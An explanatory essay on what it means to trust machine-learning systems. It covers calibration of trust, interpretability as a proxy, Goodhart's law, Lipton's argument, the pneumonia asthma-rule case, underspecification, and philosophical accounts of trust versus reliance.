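# Trust in machine-learning systems: why it is hard to define formally, and whether interpretability can stand in for it

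## What does it mean to trust a machine-learning system?

To trust a machine-learning system is to accept being vulnerable to its mistakes, in the belief that it will do what one needs it to do. Machine-learning systems are computer programs built by fitting them to data instead of writing out their rules by hand. Banks use them to score loan applicants, American hospitals to choose patients for extra care, and American courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. People ask whether they can trust these programs, but researchers have not agreed on what the question means. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi et al., 2023) covered a decade of studies and found no settled definition even of "appropriate" trust. Interpretability, the degree to which people can understand a model or its outputs, is often suggested as a substitute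 because understanding seems easier to check than trust.

### Training, testing and deployment

Most of the systems in this debate are supervised models, which developers build from past cases with known answers. A bank might have records of 50,000 former borrowers, showing each person's income, debts, payment history and whether they defaulted. The model is a mathematical function that takes an applicant's details and outputs a probability of default. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the numbers in the function, called parameters, so that its outputs move closer to the recorded outcomes.

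A good fit to those borrowers proves little, because a flexible enough function can reproduce their records without capturing any pattern that holds for other people. Developers therefore hold some records back. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) describes the usual three-way split, in which developers fit the parameters to training data, use validation data to make choices such as the model's design and when to stop training, and leave the test set untouched until everything else is frozen. If they use the test results to improve the model, those records can no longer serve as an independent test of it.

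Even a properly run test can give a misleading score if the test set is small. The same guide describes a test set of 18 cases that happens to contain only one positive. A model that gets 17 of them right scores 94.4 per cent, but so would a model that answered "no" every time. Another split of the data might give 14 out of 18, or 77.8 per cent. To reduce the effect of luck, *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) uses cross-validation, which involves dividing the data into five parts, training on four, testing on the fifth, and repeating until each part has been the test set once.

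All five parts used in cross-validation come from past records, so cross-validation does not show how the model will perform once it is deployed to score new applicants, who may differ from the old ones. The bank's records cover only people to whom it lent, whereas the deployed model scores everyone who applies. A recession may also change who defaults. Such a gap between test data and the data in use is called distribution shift. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) treats test sets as imperfect approximations of conditions after deployment and describes trust based on test results as, in essence, trust in the evaluation.

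Developers can also check a small model by reading it. In a scoring formula with six weights, they can see whether a higher income raises or lowers the score. A large neural network, which chains together many layers of simple arithmetic, can have billions of parameters. Its owner can print them all and recompute any output exactly, but no single parameter corresponds to a reason, and each output depends on a great many of them jointly. Engineers therefore call such a model a black box, even if none of it is secret. People also use the term for systems that are partly secret, such as COMPAS, a reoffending score used in American courts. Its full mathematical details are not readily available, according to *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019).

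### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and acceptance

Suppose a bank gives a loan officer a credit-scoring model. To judge whether she should trust it, we first need to specify what she would be trusting it to do. For example, the bank might promise that no more than three in a hundred applicants whom the model marks as low risk at her branch will default within two years. Jacovi and Miller call a stated behaviour like this, in a stated setting, a contract.

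The model is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it is capable of keeping to it. This is a property of the model in its setting, whether or not the officer has ever heard of the model. Trust is an attitude the officer holds. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with automatic systems, defines it as her expectation that the model will help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose by it. If a wrong score could never harm her, she might have an opinion about the model's accuracy, but the question of trust would not come up.

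Reliance is a behaviour. She relies on the model when she approves a loan because the score is good. Acceptance is the willingness, hers or the bank's, to adopt the model and go on using it. (Some philosophers hold that people can only rely on machines and never, strictly speaking, trust them; psychologists use the word anyway.)

Any of these can occur without the others. A model can satisfy its contract and still go unused, perhaps because the officers remember a bad earlier program. Lee and See cite a 1988 field study in which paper mill operators rejected automated controllers, which reduced the benefit the controllers could have brought.

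A model that fails its contract can still be popular. It may be quick and its charts may look good, while the loan defaults that would reveal its failure take two years to appear. Jacovi and Miller cite a medical case in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

The officer may trust the model and still not rely on it. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it, but lack the time to engage it or find that doing so isn't worth the effort. In an early experiment that Mehrotra and colleagues describe, Bauhs and Cooke (1994) gave people information about an expert system. The information helped them match their confidence to the system's reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

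She may also rely on the model without trusting it, because head office demands a score on every file or because she has forty applications to clear by evening. People may also rely on advice they trust less when nothing forces them to. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reports a cross-cultural study, still a preprint, in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but revised their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either.

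A bank that counts how many loan officers use the model learns about reliance and acceptance, but it learns little about what the officers think of the model and nothing about whether applicants rated low-risk repay their loans.

### Calibrated trust, misuse and disuse

If trust can exceed trustworthiness, then more trust is not always better. Lee and See plot a person's trust against the system's capability. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal, where the two match. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, and points below it represent distrust. Overtrust may lead people to misuse automation by relying on it where they should not, while distrust may lead to disuse, the rejection of automation that would have helped them. Lee and See take the terms "misuse" and "disuse" from a 1997 article by Parasuraman and Riley.

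Their example of misuse at sea is the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The paper mills are a case of disuse. At the bank, an officer who keeps approving every low-risk applicant during a recession may be misusing the model. A colleague who ignores accurate scores and judges applicants by their handshakes is disusing it.

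A single overall level of trust can hide both too much trust and too little. Suppose the model is accurate for salaried applicants and nearly useless for the self-employed. An officer who gives it middling trust for all applicants looks calibrated on average, but she trusts it too little for salaried applicants and too much for the self-employed. Lee and See therefore argue that trust should have resolution and specificity as well as calibration. Resolution means that large differences in capability produce large differences in trust, and specificity means that trust depends on the particular function and situation.

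The evidence that Lee and See collected does not clearly show that trusting people are more likely to misuse automation. In one condition of a 1993 study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, against 18.7 per cent for the others. Lee and See suggest, tentatively, that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust. A single result from one condition probably should not carry much weight, but this one does count against equating a trusting disposition with overtrust.

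Checking whether the officer's trust is calibrated requires knowing how trustworthy the model is. Nobody can observe that directly, because the contract concerns loans that have not yet run their two years.

### Three questions for a proxy

When people cannot measure a quantity directly, they measure a proxy instead. Social scientists have long done this. Jacobs and Wallach discuss income as a proxy for socioeconomic status, changes in pupils' test scores as a proxy for a teacher's effectiveness, and the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for the patient's need for it. Construct validity is how well such a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of it and insist that it is always a matter of degree. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies their framework to the use of language models to grade text.

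Three questions, drawn from this literature and from work on what happens when people optimise for a measure, can be used to judge any proxy. Does the proxy rise and fall with its target across systems? Does it change when someone changes the target? Does it still track the target once people optimise for the proxy?

A proxy should at least rise and fall with the thing it stands for, but it may do so in general and still fail for some groups. The models that selected American patients for extra care predicted future costs instead of needs. Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different costs because they had different access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose analysis Jacobs and Wallach retell, found that only 18 per cent of the patients selected by one such model were Black. A test on held-out data would not have revealed the fault, because the model could have predicted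 new patients' costs perfectly and costs would still have been the wrong thing to predict. Agreement between two measures does not always show that either is a good proxy, since two reoffending scores that both count arrests instead of crimes will tend to agree whether or not arrests are a good guide to crime.

Two things can also go together without either affecting the other. Jacovi and Miller give the example of companies with large budgets, which tend to build both better models and better interfaces. A polished interface is therefore some evidence of a good model, but, as they observe, it does not depend on the model's performance. If someone quietly swapped in a worse model, the interface would look just as good, and people who judged the model by its interface would trust it as much as before. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The concept of validity* that a test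 measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A practical way to check a proxy is to change the target deliberately and see whether the proxy changes too.

Medical researchers use a related check on surrogate endpoints, the measurements that stand in for outcomes such as death or stroke. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls for a strong association between surrogate and outcome in individual patients, and evidence that a treatment's effect on the surrogate is associated with its effect on the outcome. Blood pressure does well on this check. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, notes that lowering it has been shown to reduce heart attacks and strokes, so trials of new drugs for high blood pressure need only show that the drugs lower it. *Surrogate Biomarkers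 in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* describes two surrogates that failed. In one trial, drugs made irregular heart rhythms much less frequent after a heart attack but raised the risk of sudden death. Fluoride, used against osteoporosis, increased both bone density and the number of fractures.

In those cases, doctors acted on the proxy and the target moved in the opposite direction. These are examples of a general problem called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) quotes its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

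The simplest form of Goodhart's law requires only random error in the proxy. Write the proxy as M = G + e, where G is the target and e is the error. Choosing the systems with the highest M favors high e as well as high G, so the chosen systems are on average worse than their scores. If G and e are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a system that scores two points above average has an expected G only one point above average. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart and regard it as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

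In extremal Goodhart, hard selection can also push a system into a range where the old relation no longer holds, much as a wind gauge gives false readings in winds beyond its design limits. In causal Goodhart, an intervention changes the relation. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking, which weakens the correlation between their scores on two tests. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from machine learning. Informative answers may tend to be long, but developers who select a language model's answers by a score that favours length will get longer answers that are no better. In adversarial Goodhart, people with other aims exploit the measure. Jacobs and Wallach report that when school districts tied teachers' jobs to test scores, schools manipulated the scores and teachers taught to the test.

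### Interpretability as a proxy for two different things

We can't answer these questions until we define the target. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many mathematical disputes over how to measure fairness are really disputes over what fairness means. The same confusion could arise here, because "interpretability is a proxy for trust" can mean two different things.

On one reading, interpretability stands in for users' trust: people trust a model more when they understand it. Evidence for that has to come from people, for example from what loan officers report and do when they have an interpretable model in front of them. Everett and colleagues describe the evidence so far as mixed. On the other reading, interpretability stands in for the system's trustworthiness: models that people can understand are more likely to keep their contracts. Evidence for that has to come from how the models perform,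 and the officers' feelings do not enter into it. (Interpretability itself covers several distinct properties, so each claim has several versions.)

Either claim could be true without the other. If people trusted understandable models more whether or not the models worked, interpretability would be a fair proxy for trust, but a bank that chose its models for their interpretability would encourage misuse. If understanding a model instead helped officers see where it goes wrong, they would trust a bad model less the more interpretable it was. Interpretability would then be a poor proxy for trust, even though it helped officers calibrate their trust.

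## What did Lipton argue about accuracy, trust and interpretability?

Researchers have recommended interpretability as a way to create trust since at least the 1990s, often without defining either word. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, objected that many papers declared their models interpretable while few explained what that meant or why it mattered. He concluded that the term was ill-defined and the claims only looked scientific, rather than that everyone agreed on an unwritten definition. His reason was that the papers he surveyed wanted interpretability for different and sometimes conflicting purposes and used the word for several different properties. He sorted these properties into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which gives information about a prediction after the model has made it. His argument is conceptual and he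 ran no experiments, so the evidence for it has to come from other people's work.

### What a test score leaves out

The usual ways to score a supervised model need only its predictions and the true answers, so anyone can compute a score without understanding the model. If a bank's loan officers have seen the credit model's test results and still ask for an interpretable model, they probably care about something the results do not cover. Lipton finds that, throughout the literature, people ask for interpretability when performance on a test set fails to capture the real consequences of using the model.

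In one of Lipton's examples, an employer wants an algorithm to pick productive people ethically and legally, but nobody knows how to write ethics or legality as a number for the algorithm to maximise. The 2018 revision of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* adds a simpler case. If the only orange objects in a set of photographs are basketballs, a classifier may learn to label every orange object a basketball. It would score well on held-out photographs from the same set but mislabel a pumpkin.

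A demand for interpretability does not necessarily mean that there is a hidden objective. Officers may ask for an interpretable model because they are used to paper scorecards, or because they dislike taking advice from a machine. And when people can quantify the missing cost, developers can change the score instead of the model. If a default costs the bank ten times as much as turning away a good customer, developers can count each default ten times as heavily in training. Lipton recommends research on richer measures of this kind. Interpretability is for the remaining objectives, those "that we deem important but struggle to model formally".

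### Five motives

Trust is one of five motives that Lipton finds in the literature. The others are causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions.

Researchers looking for causes hope to use a model to learn about the world as well as to make predictions. A simple regression might show a strong association between smoking and lung cancer, or between thalidomide and birth defects. But a model trained to predict learns associations whether or not they are causal, and an unrecorded third factor may cause both variables. Scientists can therefore use an interpretable model to form hypotheses, but they still have to test them.

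Transferability means that a model keeps working despite distribution shift, such as when an online shop adds products or its customers' tastes change. Sometimes people cause the shift deliberately. Researchers have made image classifiers go wrong by altering pictures in ways that no person would notice. Credit scores have a milder version of this problem. FICO, an American credit-scoring company, trains its models by logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, and cites interpretability as a reason. Borrowers can improve their debt ratio, one of the inputs, by asking for higher credit limits and spending no more than before, but Lipton points out that this doesn't make them more able to repay. The model's interpretability does not prevent this manipulation and may make it easier.

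A model is informative if it helps a person decide, which takes more than a correct output. Lipton gives the example of a doctoral student who asks her advisor where to submit a paper. If the advisor just names a conference, she can follow the advice or ignore it, but she can't combine his knowledge with her own. A diagnostic model might help a doctor more by showing similar past cases, even if this doesn't show how the model works internally.

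The last motive is fairness. A court that uses a reoffending score wants to know that the score does not discriminate by race, and conventional accuracy measures offer little assurance of that. Lipton also discusses European rules, then new, which suggested that people should be able to contest algorithmic decisions. He argues that this requires explanations whose claims can be shown to be false, and a way to change the decision if they are. For example, if a bank says it refused a loan because of two missed payments in March, the applicant can try to disprove that. In 2016 he found little published work on interpretability that dealt with contesting decisions.

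Trust differs from the other four items on this list, which describe things a person might trust a model to do. The loan officer may trust the credit model to keep working through a recession, or to treat applicants fairly, and each is a separate contract. A form of interpretability that helps with one contract may not help with another.

### Is trust just confidence in accuracy?

Lipton then considers several things trust could mean. If it is simply confidence that a model will perform well, he argues, a sufficiently accurate model is demonstrably trustworthy and interpretability serves no purpose.

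Jacovi, Miller and colleagues argue that accuracy is not enough even for someone who cares only about correct answers. They imagine two models that are each right half the time on a yes-or-no task. One guesses at random, while the other errs systematically, and an explanation of its behaviour shows which kinds of case it tends to get right.

Suppose each model assesses 1,000 loan applicants, half of them salaried and half self-employed. The random model is right on about 250 in each group. The systematic model is right on 400 of the salaried applicants and 100 of the self-employed. Both models are 50 per cent accurate, but an officer who knows the pattern can follow the systematic model for salaried applicants, be right on 80 per cent of them, and ignore it for the self-employed. She could also do the opposite of what it recommends for the self-employed and be right on 400 of them. Knowing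 more about the random model would not help her. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

This shows that a single accuracy figure can hide what a user most needs to know, but not that she needs an interpretable model. She could have learned the same thing from a table of accuracy by employment status, and Jacovi, Miller and colleagues mention that calibrated probabilities can also have this effect. (A model's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the applicants it gives an 80 per cent chance of repaying do repay.) An explanation is more useful when nobody has thought to test the group on which the model fails.

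### Ease and real objectives

Trust might instead be subjective. Lipton notes that a person may feel more at ease with a model she understands, even if the understanding serves no obvious purpose. Interpretability could plausibly produce this kind of trust, which researchers could measure by asking people how they feel. But someone who trusts a model only because she feels at ease with it may trust it more or less than its reliability warrants.

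He also considers trust as confidence that the model will perform well on the real objectives, in the situations where people use it. His example is a crime-forecasting model that a police department uses to decide where to send officers. People may trust it to predict accurately but not to account for racial bias in its data or for its own effects. If more officers patrol a neighbourhood, they will record more offences there, and the next forecast, based on those records, will lead the department to send still more officers. Testing the model against recorded offences would not expose this problem, and its measured accuracy might even rise as the cycle continued.

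This reading fits Lipton's common thread most closely. It makes trust a belief about what the test score omits. Interpretability might help people judge those things, but the reading does not guarantee that it can. Someone who could read every weight in the crime model would still need to know how the police had collected the data.

### Handing over control

Finally, Lipton suggests that trusting a model may mean feeling comfortable about giving up control to it. Trust would then depend on which cases the model gets right as well as how many. If the model tends to make mistakes only where people also make them, people should expect to lose nothing by handing over control. But if it makes mistakes on cases that people get right, there may always be an advantage in keeping a person in charge.

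Suppose the loan officer and the model each judge the same 1,000 applicants, yes or no, and each is right on 900. If both are wrong on the same 100, they give the same answer on every applicant. The bank then gets 900 correct decisions whether the officer decides, the model decides, or the officer supervises the model.

Now suppose each is right wherever the other is wrong. They agree on 800 cases, all correctly, and disagree on 200. Handing over still gives 900 correct decisions, but if the officer could tell which answer was right in each disagreement, all 1,000 decisions would be correct.

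She may not be able to tell. If she always prefers her own answer, she is right on half of the disagreements and ends up with 900, which is what she would have achieved without the model. Tossing a coin gives the same result on average. In general, let k be the number of cases that both get wrong and p the share of disagreements that she settles correctly. Both are right on 800 + k cases and they disagree on 2(100 − k), so the number of correct decisions is

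800 + k + 2(100 − k)p.

Supervision produces (100 − k)(2p − 1) more correct decisions than the 900 the bank gets by handing over the decisions. The gain is positive only if the errors are not identical and she settles more than half of the disagreements correctly.

| Errors in common (k) | Disagreements | p = 0.4 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (identical) | 0 | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
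| 10 (as if independent) | 180 | 882 | 900 | 936 | 990 |
| 0 (disjoint) | 200 | 880 | 900 | 940 | 1,000 |

Supervision may therefore bring the advantage Lipton describes, but how much the bank gains depends on p, the share of disagreements the officer settles correctly. If the officer and the model never err on the same cases, an officer who settles only 40 per cent of disagreements correctly makes 20 more errors than the model would have made alone. An explanation of the model's outputs cannot change how far the errors overlap. It would help if it raised p, but it would do harm if it lowered p, for example by making wrong answers sound convincing.

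Making the same errors as people is also a low standard for trust. If a bank trained its model on the past decisions of prejudiced officers, the model might reproduce their mistakes exactly. The bank would lose nothing by switching to the model, but applicants would be treated no better than before. The arithmetic also weights all errors equally and depends on the overlap seen in past cases continuing in new ones.

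### The asthma rule

The best-known evidence that a good test score can conceal a dangerous model comes from an American project of the mid-1990s. In 2015 Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, described how researchers had trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals would admit patients at high risk and treat those at low risk as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5.)

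The team was also trying out a method that learned readable if-then rules but was less accurate than the networks. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that one night it produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. When the researchers asked about it at the next project meeting, the doctors said they considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals often sent those with pneumonia straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that asthmatics died less often than other patients.

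The rule fit the patient records, but it was dangerous to use when deciding whom to admit. A hospital relying on a model that rated asthmatics low-risk might send them home without the intensive care that had lowered their risk. Testing on held-out patients could not reveal this danger, because the asthmatics in the test set had received the same intensive care as those in the training set. Learning the rule would therefore improve the model's test score.

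The researchers inferred that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but according to Caruana and colleagues, they abandoned the networks because they could not tell what else might need fixing. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. They used logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

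About two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets with a newer kind of readable model, a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions. It computes a patient's risk from a sum,

β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

in which β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ depends on one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ depends on a pair of features. Doctors can view each single-feature term as a graph and each pair as a heat map, and they can delete or redraw any term that looks wrong. The model had 46 single-feature terms and 10 pairs. The researchers trained it on 9,847 patients and tested it on 4,352 others. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a method that averages many decision trees.

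The new model showed the asthma pattern again, and it also gave lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana adds heart disease and assumes the reason is the same as for asthma, that such patients get care sooner and more of it. The rule learner of the 1990s had found no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody on the project had known about those patterns.

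The case strongly supports Lipton's common thread. The mismatch between the test and the purpose was real and could have killed people, and researchers found it by reading a model. The case is weaker evidence that reading a model is a reliable check. The team found the fault in a model that was not the most accurate one, and never confirmed that the networks shared it. They could have changed the asthma entry in a patient's record and watched whether a network's output fell, but they would have needed to suspect asthma first. Researchers found one such pattern by reading the rules but missed others for about twenty years. Recognising the problem also required doctors' knowledge of how hospitals treat asthmatics, which was not in any of the models.

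Caruana also observes that the asthma pattern is not wrong in itself. An insurer that wants to forecast deaths under existing care should use it, because it will make the forecasts more accurate. Whether the model is trustworthy therefore depends on the contract, meaning what the model is trusted to do.

### Incompleteness

The pneumonia researchers lacked a full statement of their problem. They wanted to know who would die without hospital care, but their data recorded who had died with whatever care they received. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) call this incompleteness in the formalisation of the problem, and argue that it is the general reason for wanting interpretability. They distinguish it from uncertainty, which engineers can quantify and reason about when they estimate a missile's position, for example. When the problem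 statement is incomplete, nobody can say how large the resulting error is. Data from more patients would have reduced the pneumonia researchers' uncertainty but would not have solved the asthma problem.

Doshi-Velez and Kim give five scenarios in which a problem cannot be fully specified. Scientists want knowledge, but there is no complete way to state what counts as knowledge. Engineers who want a safe system usually cannot list every situation in which it might fail. People who want a fair system may hold an idea of fairness too abstract to encode, or may overlook a bias until it shows up in the results. Sometimes the system optimises a proxy for the real goal, as when a clinical program is designed to control cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will stick to the treatment. Finally, two well-defined goals, such as privacy and accurate prediction, may compete in ways nobody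 fully understands, so people have to decide case by case.

The pneumonia case is a mismatched objective in these terms, and the possibility of further hidden patterns was a safety problem.

The argument also implies that some systems need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention programs that serve advertisements, sort post by postal code, and prevent aircraft collisions, all without human intervention. These need no explanation either because errors have no serious consequences, or because people have studied the problem and tested the system in real use so thoroughly that they trust it despite its flaws. Collision avoidance is a particularly useful example because the stakes are high. If people trust such a system because of its record, interpretability cannot be a prerequisite for trust in general.

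Doshi-Velez and Kim claim only that explanations are one way to reveal the effects of a gap in a system's stated objectives. Once researchers can state the missing objective precisely, they may not need explanations for it. Researchers have done this for some notions of privacy and fairness, and their work on these has not relied on interpretability.

### Equal scores, different models

In the pneumonia data, the pattern that improved the test score was the wrong one for the purpose. A test can also fail because it supports several patterns equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) study this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a pipeline, the whole procedure that turns data into a model, underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They find this common in modern machine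 learning, including deep learning, and identify it as a key reason why models behave unexpectedly badly in use. Developers tend to treat the models as interchangeable because their test scores match.

Suppose the credit model can predict defaults equally well from a borrower's savings or from her job title, because the two are correlated in the bank's records. The model might learn to use either one, perhaps depending on the random numbers training starts with. Both versions would have the same test score. If a recession then hit some well-paid professions, the version that relied on job titles would start to fail.

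*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) shows how much such models can differ. The study used the records of 85,432 American patients to predict survival ten years after treatment for prostate cancer. Clinicians expect that, with everything else equal, a more advanced stage of cancer never improves a patient's chances. A neural network and a model built from decision trees both broke this expectation, but in very different ways, although they had learned from the same data.

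Vallon and colleagues then surveyed clinicians about which features should push the prediction in only one direction, and retrained the tree-based model under those constraints. They report that performance did not suffer. Evidently both kinds of model fit the data about equally well, so clinicians' knowledge could be used to choose between them when test performance could not. In an exploratory randomised experiment, the researchers also showed clinicians how the constrained and unconstrained models arrived at predictions for individual patients. The more the two models differed for a patient, the more apparent the difference was to the clinicians.

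A neural network and a set of decision trees come from different pipelines, so comparing them illustrates the problem less directly than comparing repeated runs of one pipeline would. Constraints also build in the clinicians' beliefs, including any mistaken ones, and an equal test score cannot show that those beliefs are right.

Underspecification even makes it harder to say which of two models is more accurate. In medical imaging, an earlier analysis by Christodoulou and colleagues estimated that in 86 per cent of papers on classifying images, the claim to outperform a rival had a more than 5 per cent chance of being false. That analysis did not allow for random seeds, the arbitrary starting values of training. If retraining a model with another seed can change its performance significantly, a small lead over a rival is weaker evidence than it seems. *Accounting for Underspecification in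 Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) added this source of variation in simulations and found that researchers need more evidence to claim superiority. Its results are preliminary, but they count against the idea that accuracy is the simple, objective part of trust.

None of this shows that interpretability is the only remedy. Vallon and colleagues list three kinds of stress test from D'Amour's work, all of which can work on a black box. Developers can check performance on subgroups, check it on data from a different source, or alter an input in a specific way and see whether the output responds as it should. Someone has to think of each test beforehand. Reading a model may reveal a problem nobody was looking for, as it did with asthma, if the model is readable and the reader knows the subject.

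### Misleading explanations and lost accuracy

Having found a use for interpretability, Lipton warns about two ways in which the pursuit of it can go wrong.

The first concerns post-hoc explanations. Developers who choose explanations because people like them may, deliberately or not, train a system to produce plausible but misleading ones. This is another example of Goodhart's law, because people's satisfaction becomes a worse measure of an explanation once developers optimise for it. Lipton cites a system by Krening and colleagues in which one model chooses moves in a game and another puts the strategy into words. The second model learns to reproduce explanations that human players had given, so its explanations may sound sensible without describing how the first model chose. He notes that institutions have also given misleading explanations in hiring and college admissions, attributing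 decisions to virtues such as leadership or originality when this disguised racial or gender discrimination. Similarly, an explanation of a credit model's decision could cite a short credit history when the refusal depended on the applicant's postcode.

Lipton also argues that some objections to black boxes would rule out any model that could match or surpass people on complex tasks. Developers might win doctors' trust in the short term by offering transparent models, but slow the improvement of health care. He advises anyone who gives up accuracy for transparency to check that they have a good reason and are not just giving in to an institution's prejudice against unfamiliar techniques.

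The pneumonia team gave up a good deal of predictive power on one dataset. They did so because they had found one dangerous pattern and had no way to look for others in the networks, not out of habit. Giving up accuracy is not always necessary. Caruana reports that the later additive model was as accurate as the best networks the team had trained on the same data. But that model used 46 medical features, each of which means something to a doctor, and the result may not carry over to images or text, where a single pixel or letter means very little.

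Lipton's 2017 paper "The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!" takes its title from a common objection to black-box models. He argues that the objection is not a sufficient foundation for a field of research, and asks what exactly stakeholders won't accept, what they want instead, and whether their wishes are reasonable and feasible. A doctor who rejects a pneumonia model may want evidence from her own hospital, which a trial could provide. She may be worried about who is liable if a patient dies, which is a matter for lawyers. Or she may want to know which patients the model gets wrong, in which case an explanation or a table of its errors might help.

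## Can a model be trusted, or only relied on?

Lipton asked what people want when they say they want to trust a model. Many philosophers would object that trusting a model is impossible, because people can trust only other people, or perhaps institutions made up of people. On this view, the loan officer can rely on the bank's credit model, either too much or too little, but if she says she trusts it, she is speaking loosely or is mistaken about what kind of thing it is. If these philosophers are right, a formal definition of trust based on the model's performance may leave out what makes trust more than reliance.

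### Reliance plus an extra factor

To rely on something is to act on the supposition that it will behave in a certain way. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting!*, take this definition from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg and give seat belts and heating systems as examples of things we rely on. Most philosophers think trust is reliance plus something more, which Katherine Hawley called an "extra factor".

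Annette Baier (1986) illustrated the difference between trust and reliance with Immanuel Kant, whose daily walk was supposedly so punctual that the people of Königsberg relied on it to time their own routines. If Kant had stayed at home one afternoon, his neighbours might have been late for something, but they could hardly have said he had let them down.

Philosophers often distinguish trust from reliance by whether a failure can be a betrayal or only a disappointment. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, gives the examples of a computer that won't start, a lift that is out of order, and a dog that tears up the couch. These are disappointing but not betrayals, whereas a friend who passes on a secret betrays the person who confided in him. Ryan also borrows a case from Nancy Potter in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. If they know this,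 they can predict his behaviour and rely on it without trusting him. What trust adds to reliance can therefore be missing even when the other party is a person who has always behaved well.

Baier argues that trust differs from mere reliance because when we trust people, we rely on their goodwill towards us. Karen Jones (1996) adds that we also expect the other person to be moved by the thought that we are counting on her. Richard Holton (1994) objected to Baier's account that relying on someone's goodwill is not enough for trust, since a confidence trickster may rely on his victim's goodwill to get the victim's money without trusting the victim. Holton suggests that we take a "participant stance" towards people we trust, which includes being ready to feel betrayed if they let us down.

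Russell Hardin defines trust as encapsulated interest. I trust you if I believe you have your own reasons to take my interests into account, usually because you want our relationship to continue. A regular customer can trust a shopkeeper in this way without thinking the shopkeeper is fond of her.

Hawley proposes that to trust someone to do something is to believe that she has a commitment to do it and to rely on her to meet it. To distrust her is to believe that she has the commitment but not to rely on her to meet it. If there is no commitment, neither attitude is appropriate. This explains the Kant case, since he had never committed to going for a walk, and why most people neither trust nor distrust their doctor to repair their car.

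A credit model has no goodwill towards the loan officer and no interest in keeping her as a user. Commitment is less clear-cut, because the bank, though not the model, did promise that few low-risk applicants would default.

### The argument against trusting models

Ryan and Joshua Hatherley (2020) both argue that trust in AI is a category mistake. With its assumptions spelled out, their shared argument runs as follows:

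1. Trusting something takes more than predicting that it will perform well.
2. What it takes is that the trusted thing can itself act from goodwill, or can itself bear responsibility for doing what it ought to do.
3. Machine-learning models have no goodwill and cannot bear responsibility.
4. People can therefore rely on models but cannot trust them.

Ryan defends the first step by criticising what he calls the rational account of trust, on which trusting someone is just calculating that they will probably do what is expected of them. Models easily satisfy this account, since they can be competent, people can be confident in them, and people are vulnerable to their mistakes. But the account also implies that the sexist employer's staff trust him, so Ryan concludes that it describes reliance rather than trust. He also cites Onora O'Neill's observation that we expect competent people with the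 same evidence to agree about how reliable someone is, but not about whether to trust him. Countries sign peace treaties with enemies who have broken their word before, so trust can exceed what the past record supports.

That last point probably does more to distinguish trust from reliance than to show that we should trust models. If we trust a former enemy more than his record supports, he may be encouraged to live up to that trust. But a loan officer who gives a credit model more credence than its record supports won't improve the model, and she will approve more bad loans.

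The second step rests on accounts of what trust adds to reliance. Ryan says that when we trust a friend with a secret, we expect him to keep it because he cares about us, not because he would get into trouble for telling. Philosophers who emphasise responsibility say that we also hold people to what they ought to do. Hatherley, quoted in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), says that we rely on people when we predict how they will behave and trust them when we judge that they ought to behave that way.

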